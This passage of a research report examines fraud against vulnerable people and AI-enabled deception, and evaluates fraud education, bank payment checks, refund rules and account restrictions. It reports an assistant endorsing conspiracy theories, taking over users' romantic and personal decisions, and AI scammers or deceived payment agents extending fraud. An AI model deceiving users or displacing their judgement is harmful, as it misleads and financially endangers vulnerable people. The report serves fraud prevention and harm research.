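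The length of a relationship may matter less for whether a person believes a deceiver than for what happens afterward. In the quiz experiments, most of the AI's influence appeared in the first conversation, and Wongbandue's chat was short. A longer relationship gives a deceiver time to make more requests, learn what the person fears and wait until the person has money.

Privacy is a separate risk because it can keep other people from spotting the deception. Al Levine's nephew recognised the fake investment once he looked at the account, but by then the money was gone. Conversations with an assistant are private by default, so friends may never learn that someone based a decision on a chatbot's advice.

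Some users go further and hand their judgement to the assistant. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used software that summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy to find those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

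In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send, and Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. These exchanges often ran to 50 or 100 messages. In another group, users called the assistant "Master" or "guru", said it knew better than they did, and asked its permission for basic decisions, some of which concerned money or physical safety.

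Problems were concentrated in subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health, and were generally more common when the user was vulnerable or treated the assistant as an authority. Severe problems were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, or roughly 5,000 in this sample. At that rate, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 such conversations daily.

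The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what users did next. Some did show users acting on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, or sending messages it had written and then regretting them. But an assistant can write a romantic message that the user regrets without stating anything false, so these figures don't measure deception. They are better evidence that some people would follow a confident falsehood if they received one.

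Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe problems. A company that watches only for complaints could miss these users, as a bank can miss a fraud victim who insists that everything is fine. Problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

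### Decisions that nobody can undo

The best-supported prediction about patterns of use is that people who get no feedback will keep trusting an inaccurate AI, as they did in the quiz experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that questions about relationships and life choices often have no agreed correct answer, so users may never get clear feedback on the questions where they most want help.

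The amount of harm depends on what is at stake. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 people a bad recipe and ten people bad pension advice, and half of each group follow it. If the recipe wastes $5 of food per person and the pension advice costs each person $20,000, the recipe costs $2,500 in total, while the rarer mistake costs $100,000, or 40 times as much. Similarly, a small share of scams against older Americans accounts for most of the money lost.

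Users are likely to suffer more harm from decisions they may not be able to reverse, such as approving a payment, than from ones they can easily put right, such as cooking a bad meal. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a US Senate investigation into the three largest banks that own Zelle, an American instant-transfer service. It reports that in 2023 these banks reimbursed victims of authorised scams 12% of the time, compared with 38% for victims of unauthorised fraud. Other decisions are even harder to reverse, such as stopping a medical treatment or, in Wongbandue's case, leaving home at night.

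AI agents that can make payments or send messages may remove the user's last chance to refuse. In an ordinary scam, the victim has to approve the payment. If the victim has already given an agent permission to spend, the scammer may only have to deceive the agent. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, but they could read the drafts before sending them.

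Agents could also make victims more alike. In one of Herley's examples, the share of potential victims worth pursuing fell from 34% to about 2% when the scammer had to use a different trick on each of 20 small groups instead of one trick on everybody. Differences between people therefore protect them, because a story that fools one person fails on another. If millions of people use the same agent, one trick might work on all of them. But an agent might also resist tricks that work on frightened or lonely people, so we can't conclude from these arguments that total losses would rise.

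### Might frequent users learn caution?

People who use AI every day see more of its mistakes, so they might become harder to mislead. Yazan and colleagues' results partly support this. Frequent users rated themselves more knowledgeable about chatbots and AI, and people with more of this knowledge answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong.

But frequent users also trusted chatbots more, and people with more trust answered less accurately when the chatbot was wrong. The two effects nearly cancel out. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that people who used chatbots one standard deviation more than average had only about 5% higher odds of answering correctly, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The study also doesn't show that using chatbots caused either the knowledge or the trust.

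Frequent users also encounter more errors. Someone who asks ten times as many questions has to become ten times better at avoiding harmful mistakes to suffer the same number. Whether they learn to do this probably depends on what they use AI for. A programmer finds out quickly when code doesn't run, while someone who asks whether to leave a partner may never know if the advice was good.

How often someone uses AI doesn't predict their risk well on its own. Someone who uses it all day and checks its important claims may be safer than someone who consults it once, in a crisis, about their life savings.

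### The predictions and their evidence

The ratings of strength in this table apply to harm involving AI, even where the evidence comes from human scammers.

| Prediction | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper conversations will lead scammers to pursue poorer and more doubtful people | Inferred from Herley's model and insiders' accounts | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size |
| People with cognitive decline will be easier to mislead once an AI reaches them | Shown with a human caller, plus one documented AI case | Moderate |
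| Lonely people will suffer more harm from AI companions | Inferred from a link between loneliness and companion use | Weak |
| People in financial or medical distress will suffer more from the same loss or error | Inferred | Moderate for severity, weak for frequency |
| Young job-seekers will lose money to AI-run fake employers | Shown only with human scammers | Moderate |
| People will accept wrong AI answers more readily on topics that feel familiar | Shown with AI by Yazan and colleagues | Moderate |
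| Confident experts will trust AI too much outside their own field | Inferred | Weak |
| Weeks of private contact will make people more compliant | Shown only with human scammers, since the AI trial lasted a week | Moderate |
| Warmth will make people agree more with wrong answers | Shown with AI in one experiment | Fairly weak |
| People who get no feedback will keep trusting an inaccurate AI | Shown with AI in controlled experiments | Strong |
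| Irreversible decisions will cause a large share of the serious harm | Inferred from the size of the losses | Moderate |
| Agents that can pay or send messages will increase losses | Inferred | Weak |
| Frequent users will be safer | Tested with AI, with mixed results | Weak |

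## Do fraud education and warnings protect people?

Lessons and warnings can make people more likely to refuse a test scam, usually for a few weeks or months. There is much less evidence that they save people money. Researchers checked two large campaigns, one by a Danish bank and one by the Swedish police, against records of actual fraud and found no clear effect from either.

### Knowledge, recognition and money

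Fraud education can aim to teach people about scams, to help them tell scams from genuine offers, or to reduce the money they lose. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. Someone may know how a scam works but fail to recognise it during a phone call, or may suspect a scam and pay anyway, as Jean Booth did.

Most studies measure knowledge or recognition, probably because they are easier to test. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria, where lessons improved participants' knowledge and increased their trust in digital financial services. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a game in India and measured how well people could identify scams. Smith and Akman concluded that a month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand, which distributed 282,000 flyers, raised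 awareness and increased reporting. However, *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) notes that Smith and Akman had limited evidence on whether the campaign reduced fraud.

### Telephone warnings to past victims

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them and either warned them about the scam the researchers planned to try, warned them about a different scam, or asked about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called with a fake offer. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, the caller said the person qualified for a federal grant and offered help with the application for $279. The person could take up the offer just by accepting a package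 containing information and an invoice.

Both warnings made people less likely to accept without hesitation. The warning about the same scam led to more outright refusals but worked only at two weeks. The warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks but also increased "skeptical acceptance", in which people voiced doubts and took the package anyway. Some of these people might have gone on to pay.

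This is strong evidence that a phone call can change behaviour, because the participants did not know they were in a study. An earlier AARP Foundation trial also found that warnings worked. It tested 119 people whose names appeared on fraudsters' call sheets, but did so within five days of the warning. In the trial by Scheibe and colleagues, the caller made only a fraudulent offer, so the trial can't show whether people became better at recognising scams or just more likely to refuse any stranger who phoned.

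### Short lessons and reminders

In *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) tested short online lessons on a representative sample of American adults. They invited 2,600 people and randomly assigned them to a video about investment fraud, a text on the same subject or no lesson. Participants then considered three investments, two of which showed signs of fraud. Both lessons reduced interest in the fraudulent investments without lowering people's opinion of the legitimate one, so they seem to have helped people recognize fraud rather than just made them more suspicious.

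Six months later, only people who had received a reminder at three months were still less interested in the fraudulent investments. In the trial plan registered by Burke and Perez-Arce (2019), the reminder was a second lesson in the other format, so people who had watched the video received the text. The reminded group therefore took the last test only three months after its most recent lesson. Participants also had no money at stake, and turning down an imaginary investment is easier than turning down one from a friend who has been texting for weeks.

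### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A person who flags every message as a scam will catch every scam but reject every genuine message too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, separates sensitivity (how well someone tells the two apart) from caution (how readily they raise the alarm). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

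d′ = z(share of scams flagged) − z(share of genuine messages flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing.

Suppose someone flags 60% of scams and 20% of genuine messages. After a warning, they flag 80% of scams and 40% of genuine messages:

before: d′ = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

after: d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1

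The person has become more suspicious but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. A researcher who tested them only on scams would report an improvement of 20 percentage points.

Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If 10 of 1,000 messages are scams, this person now catches eight instead of six, but wrongly flags 396 genuine messages instead of 198. That is 99 extra false alarms for each extra scam caught. This may be worthwhile if each false alarm leads to a quick check, but not if the person deletes letters from their doctor.

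Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, found this pattern in an experiment with 106 students and 108 older adults (average age about 70). Everyone judged 24 emails, half of them scams, then did one of three activities and judged 24 new emails. One group read a list of warning signs. Another read the list and then clicked on the warning signs in three scam emails. A control group saw the same three emails but received no advice.

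| Group | Scams flagged before | Scams flagged after | Genuine emails flagged before | Genuine emails flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70% | 67% | 35% | 37% |
| List only | 74% | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| List and practice | 70% | 81% | 41% | 54% |

After the practice, people wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine emails. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell fraudulent emails from genuine ones, did not change significantly (d′ calculated from these averages was about 0.75 before and 0.78 after). Yet both groups that received advice became more confident in their answers. Older and younger adults did not differ reliably in sensitivity or caution.

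The training may have had this effect because people practised only on scams, and because the warning signs included urgency and requests to click a link, which are common in genuine emails. DeLiema and colleagues (2025) had better results with a program in which people labelled both real and fraudulent emails and websites and immediately learned whether they were right. Their accuracy improved, and the improvement lasted two to three weeks. Written tips helped only at first. The two studies suggest that people need practice with genuine messages as well as fake ones, though the studies also differed in other ways.

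### Phishing training in a hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, tested training on people at work rather than volunteers. UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned them to a control group or one of four kinds of training. Employees in the training groups saw a lesson whenever they clicked on a phishing link, while the control group saw only an error page.

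The training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about vacation policy. A scammer who finds a more tempting story can therefore easily cancel out the benefit of this training.

A lesson may still help someone who studies it, despite the small effect. Only employees who clicked saw a lesson, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% ended with the employee completing the lesson. People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had received one but not finished it. The lesson may have helped them, or careful people may have been more likely to finish. The trial measures the effect of this kind of training across an organisation whose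 staff are busy and can close the page.

All employees also had to take an annual security course. Those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it fits earlier studies in which gains on security quizzes disappeared after one to five months.

Some of the benefit of training may come from reminding people that phishing exists. Lain and colleagues found that employees who received training did no better than those who were emailed a warning of consequences if they failed again. In their earlier study of 14,000 employees, those who received training clicked more often than the control group. Clicking on a link is only a first step towards a loss, so none of these studies can show how much money training saves.

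### Campaigns and actual fraud

In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a warning to clients over 40 through its online banking portal. It told them to hang up and call the bank if anyone phoned to ask for personal information or a login code. Jensen and colleagues compared 247 clients who became fraud victims in the six months before or after the message with 1,200 other clients. They found no evidence that the message reduced fraud. The proportion of victims over 40 rose disproportionately afterwards, though this doesn't mean the message caused the rise.

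The warning was relevant to most of the fraud before and after it, since criminals obtained login details by phone in 149 of the 247 cases. Many clients may not have read it, or may have forgotten it by the time a criminal called. An anti-fraud expert at the bank also pointed out that it is odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank.

A postcard campaign by the Swedish police also had no detectable effect. In early 2023 the police sent advice about telephone scams to all 1.2 million households with someone aged 70 or over. In *Evaluating the impact of an informational postcard campaign on telephone scams*, Jakobsson and Gerell (2024) compared the number of reported victims aged 70 to 74 with the number aged 65 to 69, who were too young to be targeted. Their main estimate was about one extra victim a week in the older group, with a margin of error of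 about 3.5.

Neither result proves that the campaign had no effect. The police also used newspapers and social media, which reached both age groups, so the Swedish comparison measures only what the postcards added. If the postcards encouraged more victims to go to the police, the extra reports could have hidden a fall in fraud. Jakobsson and Gerell suggest comparing small losses with large ones, which victims would probably report anyway, but they had no data on losses. Jensen and colleagues studied whether clients became victims rather than how much they lost.

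Langton and colleagues (2025) found a small benefit from a more targeted campaign. They sent a series of letters, brochures and flyers to households that had already fallen for mail fraud. Over the next four months, these households were less likely to respond to another mail scam than similar households that received nothing. The campaign contacted high-risk people repeatedly, which may be why it did better than a single message to everyone.

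### Why people who know about a scam still pay

*Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) discusses a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims already knew about the method scammers used on them. We would need a comparison with people who resisted to tell whether that knowledge helps. If 90% of those people also knew the method, knowledge would still be associated with much lower odds of becoming a victim. It may be more revealing that 67.4% of victims had not considered that they might be dealing with a scam.

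Daiku and colleagues tested whether distraction stops people from using a warning. They warned some of their 162 participants about a made-up effect in which white text on a black background makes readers gullible, and said that con artists use it. Participants later saw a bottled water advertisement in white text on black, which some read carefully and others read while doing arithmetic.

Among careful readers of a bottled-water advertisement, the warning raised the average rating of how manipulative the advertiser was from 4.20 to 5.01 out of 7. Among readers distracted by arithmetic, it made no significant difference (4.35 without the warning and 4.47 with it). The advertisement is not much like a call about an arrest warrant, but the fear and constant instructions in such a call could distract people at least as much as arithmetic does.

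Victims can also see a warning and explain it away. In interviews reported in *Mental States*, about 53% of scam victims said the payment platform had shown them a warning. About 35% had skipped it. Some took it for a general notice or a fault in the platform, and about 12% asked the scammer about it, which gave the scammer a chance to explain it.

In Alberts and colleagues' experiment, training increased confidence without improving judgement, which could make people more vulnerable to scams. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* cites a finding that 95.2% of victims of "It's Me" fraud, in which callers typically pretend to be relatives, had believed they would not be scammed. But if most people believe this, the figure doesn't show that confidence caused the losses.

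### Which lessons survive AI?

Alberts and colleagues taught people to look for misspellings, a sign of fraud that AI easily removes. Advice to listen for an odd voice is not much better, because people often mistake artificial voices for real ones even after hearing examples.

Other warning signs are still partly useful. AI doesn't let a scammer send email from a bank's real address, so a wrong address is still worth noticing. A scammer also has to ask for money or information eventually, however well written the message is. Urgency is a less reliable sign, because a scammer using software that can chat cheaply for weeks has little need to hurry anyone.

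Advice to refuse the request, hang up and call back on a known number doesn't depend on spotting a fake. It works equally well against an unconvincing impersonator and a perfect voice clone, and delays a genuine caller by only a few minutes. The number has to come from somewhere other than the suspicious message. In the Rush experiment, the people who rang the fake agency used the number in the message.

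The Danish result suggests that this advice is harder to follow than to understand. The advice also offers little protection against romance-baiting, because the victim has no independent number for a person who doesn't exist. A better rule in that case is to refuse any investment an online acquaintance suggests, however long the friendship has lasted. That rule would have protected Al Levine, whose own checks failed to do so.

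Some newer training does address AI. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) describes simulated scams for undergraduates in which the scammer adapts to their replies. Participants reported more vigilance towards AI-generated fraud, which could mean better judgement or just more suspicion. A convincing test would mix genuine messages with AI-written scams, or real voices with cloned ones, and test people again months later. It would also record whether they called back to check, since doing so is most likely to protect them from a good imitation.

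When the falsehood comes from an ordinary assistant, the equivalent advice is to check important claims outside the conversation. A general warning seems to do little. In the quiz experiments, most people who were warned but got no feedback still followed an always-wrong AI when they were unsure.

### Does education shift blame to victims?

One objection to fraud education is that it treats a crime as the victim's mistake. If a bank has told customers how to spot a scam, those who lose money can look careless. Many victims already blame themselves, including 47% of the 600 surveyed by FINRA in 2015. Shame can stop victims from telling their family or bank, who might prevent the next payment. Jensen and colleagues note that banks may have other reasons to run campaigns, such as improving their relationships with clients.

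People who know more about scams seem less susceptible to them. The sceptics in the Rush experiment had higher scam awareness than those who cooperated. DeLiema, Li and Mottola (2023) found that people who already knew about a scam when it reached them were 80% less likely to respond. The FINRA Foundation also links a lack of prior knowledge to a higher risk of losing money. Some of this association may come from memory, since people who recognised a scam are more likely to remember having heard of it. But the randomised trials by Scheibe and Burke avoid this problem and show that warnings can change at least some decisions.

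Education can be useful without making victims responsible for their losses. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees clicked on at least one phishing link in eight months, even though they knew their employer sent simulated ones. If most people make such a mistake within a year, it is unreasonable to treat one mistake as proof of negligence. Mass campaigns have also had weak results, so we should not assume that a warning protected the customer who received it.

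The wording of advice can also reduce blame. Telling people to "learn to spot a fake" implies that a victim failed to do so, and AI is making fakes harder to spot. Advice to "always call back" gives everyone the same routine, including people who are sure the caller is genuine.

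## Do delays, bank checks and outside contact stop losses?

An interruption can prevent a loss even if the victim still trusts the scammer. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the value of authorised payment scams fell by about a fifth after a regulator made banks refund most victims. There is much less evidence on individual measures, such as holding a payment or phoning a relative, partly because banks tend to introduce several at once.

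Fraud education works only if the victim recognises the scam in time, but an interruption can work even if they don't, by giving them more time, bringing in somebody the scammer doesn't control, or blocking the payment. It can still limit losses after the victim has started paying. Al Levine paid his scammers in several instalments, so if his nephew had looked at the trading account after the first $20,000, Levine might have kept the other $251,000.

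A delay alone probably helps most against scams that depend on panic. Charlotte Cowles handed over her cash within hours, and a hold until the next morning would have given her husband a chance to notice that something was wrong. But "Daisy" had spent weeks winning Levine's trust and could easily have explained a short delay, so he needed a second opinion or a block on the payment.

### Training bank staff

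AARP developed BankSafe, an online course that teaches staff at banks and credit unions to stop the financial exploitation of older customers. Its 2018 pilot involved 1,816 employees at 82 institutions. According to AARP, researchers at Virginia Tech compared employees who had taken the course with a control group that had not for six months. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* says the trained group saved 16 times as much money as the control group in total and 12 times as much per person.

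These multiples are based on fairly small sums. According to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*, trained staff stopped nearly $1 million from leaving older customers' accounts, compared with $54,384 for untrained staff. One customer accounted for $500,000 of the trained group's total. Without that customer, the trained group would have saved roughly seven times as much as the untrained group in total and five times as much per person. The difference is still large, but the estimate is imprecise because removing one customer cuts it by more than half.

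Trained staff also reported exploitation at four times the rate of untrained staff, so they may have both had more successes and recorded a larger share of them. AARP designed the course and helped evaluate it.

Exploitation also includes more than scams. American Banker's *Banks get help from AARP to spot elder abuse* reports that family members commit 60% of elder abuse, so BankSafe may have protected some of the money from relatives rather than strangers. The pilot is fairly good evidence that training makes staff intervene more, but weaker evidence of how much money this keeps from scammers.

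### Name checks and payment holds

Confirmation of Payee, a British service, compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. It can expose a caller who claims to be from the tax office but wants the money sent to a private individual. Britain's largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering about 90% of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). British consumers still lost £460 million in 2023 to authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the customer approves the transfer, so many still succeed despite the check. Losses might have been higher without it, but Frontier Economics doesn't estimate its effect.

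Payment holds are just as hard to assess. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they investigate. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that it had begun holding higher-risk payments and that its scam losses were about 50% below its forecast. But the firm had also added detection software, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money, and a forecast is a weak baseline.

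Some British banks also have specialist teams who phone customers about risky payments and try to get them to reconsider, which staff call "breaking the spell". Giving customers a second opinion during the delay is probably better than leaving them alone with the scammer for four days.

### Relatives as a second opinion

American brokerage firms have to ask customers to name a trusted contact, whom the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. The contact gets no control over the account. Under FINRA's rules, firms may also hold suspicious withdrawals by customers aged 65 and over, initially for up to 15 business days. Levine's nephew would have been an excellent contact, but the figures on elder abuse suggest that some customers would name someone who would exploit them. There is little evidence on how much money trusted contacts save.

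Many older people already rely informally on relatives. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups about scams in which a caller uses AI to imitate a family member, often a grandchild in trouble. The participants were 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States.

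Participants described several defences. Some followed a grandson's advice to let unknown callers leave a message, but people who ignored such calls had missed important ones, including urgent medical notifications. Others would phone relatives to check the story, which fails if nobody answers. Some families had agreed on a code word. One woman asked a caller claiming to be her grandson which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up.

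LaRubbio and colleagues point out that code words and family questions protect only people who become suspicious enough to use them. A family could avoid this problem by requiring the code word for every request for money, however genuine the voice sounds. A code word is safer than a question about grandchildren's names, which a scammer may find online.

The study recorded what people said they did or would do, and didn't measure losses. All the participants lived in one facility, and many had younger relatives to advise them. People without close family, or whose new "partner" has turned them against their family, would need help from elsewhere.

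### Operation Level Up

The FBI launched Operation Level Up in January 2024 to contact people who are still sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025) describes how investigators find them. Cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger, so investigators can identify wallets that receive stolen money and, with help from exchanges, trace the payments back to the people who sent them, even if those people haven't reported anything.

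In 2025 the operation notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $225.9 million, or about $59,800 each. By April 2026 the operation had notified almost 9,000 victims since its launch and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*.

The FBI's annual report doesn't explain how it estimates these savings. The best clue is in WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*, where an agent describes them as additional funds that people "had planned to send" to the scammers. If that is the method, the estimate probably relies on what victims say they planned to send and counts all of it as saved. But some of these people would have failed to get the loan they needed or grown suspicious at the next demand even without the FBI's call, and others may have kept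 paying after it. Comparing victims whom agents reached immediately with similar victims reached a month later would give a much better estimate.

The claimed saving per person isn't absurd, though. In WRTV's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible*, an FBI supervisor puts the average loss in these scams at about $140,000. Agents stopped one victim from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and another from selling her house to invest $500,000. They also referred 38 people for suicide intervention in 2025, a benefit the financial estimate leaves out.

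A warning from outside can fail to stop losses when the victim doesn't believe it. A woman named Karen told WMAR-2 News that the FBI emailed her about her account and she thought the email was a scam. She lost more than $3 million in all, some of it after the warning. Her suspicion was reasonable, given what happened to Cowles, but a call to the local FBI office could have shown that the warning was real.

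The FBI also asks banks to freeze money that victims have already sent. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze 58% of the money. This rate covers only cases reported soon enough for a freeze to be worth trying. Only 64 of the 642 cases with victims aged 60 and over involved investment scams, although older people lose more money to these scams than to any other kind.

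### Britain makes banks pay

Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of authorised payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who took too little care, but neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

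Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the regulator hired, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The table combines both changes for every £100 that scammers took before the rule.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers take | £100 | £79 |
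| Payment firms refund | £54 | £51 |
| Victims lose | £46 | £28 |

Victims lose £18 less. About half of that comes from the fall in fraud and the rest from firms refunding a larger share, which shifts the loss to firms rather than reducing it. Frontier Economics estimates the two gains at £34 million and £39 million a year. Firms' total refunds hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount.

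UK Finance's figures show an increase in authorised fraud in 2025. They differ from these results mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, whereas the evaluation counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern payments made before the rule took effect. Because of this delay, the evaluation can't yet show whether the rule reduced investment scams.

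It is also hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by no more than 23%. But firms with unusually high rates one year often move closer to the average the next, even if nothing changes. The interviews are more persuasive. One firm said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

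Some scammers may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Firms also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, and also reduced scams that victims haven't yet reported, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. This estimate assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. Frontier Economics expects that it would have grown, which would make the benefit larger.

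The evaluation found no evidence for critics' worry that refunds will make customers careless, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed.

The regulator reports a higher figure than 65%, saying that firms refunded 88% of losses on claims covered by the rule, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026 (PSR, 2026). Only 301,500 of customers' 438,300 claims were covered, so the 65% figure is a better guide to what victims as a whole got back. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026 (PSR, *APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

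### Singapore blocks accounts, Australia sets duties

A 2025 law in Singapore lets police order banks to restrict the account of someone the police believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person objects. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) says the law is intended for people who insist, despite the evidence, that nobody is scamming them. Police consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

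An order stops transfers, cash withdrawals and credit, though the person can apply for money for living expenses. It lasts 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that the government argued existing safeguards were inadequate because victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of cases.

Singapore police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, one had ended because police judged the person no longer at risk, and two had reached the legal time limit. An order can therefore expire before police decide the danger has passed.

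Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, but 12 orders can't explain much of that drop when the country recorded 26,587 scam cases in six months of 2024. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits many measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation.

Australia has taken a third approach. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires industries designated by the government to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, starting with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Victims have no automatic right to a refund and must show that a company failed in its duties. That gives companies less reason than the British rule does to stop scams that get past reasonable precautions. But the framework can cover the platforms where many scams begin, and some people told Frontier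 Economics that the omission of these platforms is the main gap in the British rule. The framework is too new for a comparable evaluation of its effect on losses.

### When the victim helps the scammer

Banks often question customers about unusual payments, and scammers prepare for this. In the Massachusetts case, the operators of the fake trading platform allegedly coached the victim to get round restrictions on a genuine account, and Levine misled his financial adviser. A bank that relies on the customer's explanation will miss cases like these, even if its staff are well trained.

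Checks on the receiving account avoid this problem, because the victim can't vouch for an account they know nothing about. The receiving bank may notice that a new account is taking large payments from strangers and passing them on within minutes. This is one reason to make the receiving firm pay half of each refund, as Britain does. These firms generally paid nothing before the rule.

Cryptocurrency weakens most of these protections. A victim often first moves money to a crypto account in their own name, so a name check finds a match. The next transfer goes to the scammer and is almost impossible to reverse. One FBI agent told WMAR-2 News that only one of about 60 victims he had called got any money back. Britain's refund rule doesn't cover payments to crypto exchanges, and the value of scams that used them rose from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. That rise began before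 the rule, so scammers switching to crypto to avoid it explains at most part of the increase.

### The cost of stopping genuine payments

Even a very accurate system stops more legitimate money than scam money, because scams are a small share of payments. In the year after Britain's rule took effect, scammers took about £116 of every £1 million that customers sent through Faster Payments, the country's main instant-transfer system. If a bank's software stopped 80% of the scam money and wrongly stopped only 0.1% of the rest, it would stop about £93 of scam money and £1,000 of legitimate payments for every £1 million sent.

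That protection may justify a phone call and an hour's wait. A long block is much more serious because it can make someone lose a house purchase or stop them from helping a real friend. Frontier Economics found more friction for risky payments and potentially vulnerable customers, but only limited evidence of wider harm. Faster Payments kept growing, but national totals would hardly change if banks treated a few thousand people badly.

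Singapore's orders restrict autonomy far more. Ten of the 12 people under them asked police for money for daily expenses, and police approved the requests. The government has decided not to prioritise gentler restrictions, such as a spending limit, because banks said these would require significant changes to their systems. The orders are easier to defend when police have strong evidence about the recipient than when they think the customer is making a foolish choice.

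### If an AI ran the scam

Controls on receiving accounts, cryptocurrency tracing and transfer freezes should work about as well against an AI as against a human scammer, because both need somewhere to put the money. An AI could make these controls harder to apply by taking many small payments, which attract less attention.

Delays would probably be less useful against AI scammers. A human scammer may give up on a victim whose bank holds every payment, but software can keep chatting for months at little cost, perhaps until a restriction order expires. It could also write convincing answers to a bank's questions while the customer was still on the phone. A delay would still help if the bank or a relative used it to give the victim information from outside the conversation with the scammer.

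Personal contact is harder to expand. In Operation Level Up's first year, the FBI notified about 4,300 victims and received more than 41,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud. If AI multiplied the number of victims, agents would reach a smaller share of them unless the FBI hired many more people or automated its warnings. Victims might find automated warnings even harder to tell from a scam.

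A family code word protects against a perfect voice clone as long as the family keeps it secret and always asks for it. It doesn't protect against an AI that poses as a new friend. Training branch staff helps only if the customer deals with a person, so it would help little when an AI agent pays for the customer. The bank could still hold the agent's payment and contact the customer directly.

Most of these measures wouldn't catch bad financial advice that an ordinary assistant confidently gives its user. The bank would see a normal payment to a genuine company whose name matches the account. Britain's refund rule wouldn't apply either, because the money would have gone where the customer intended.

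## Which changes to AI systems reduce deception or its effects?

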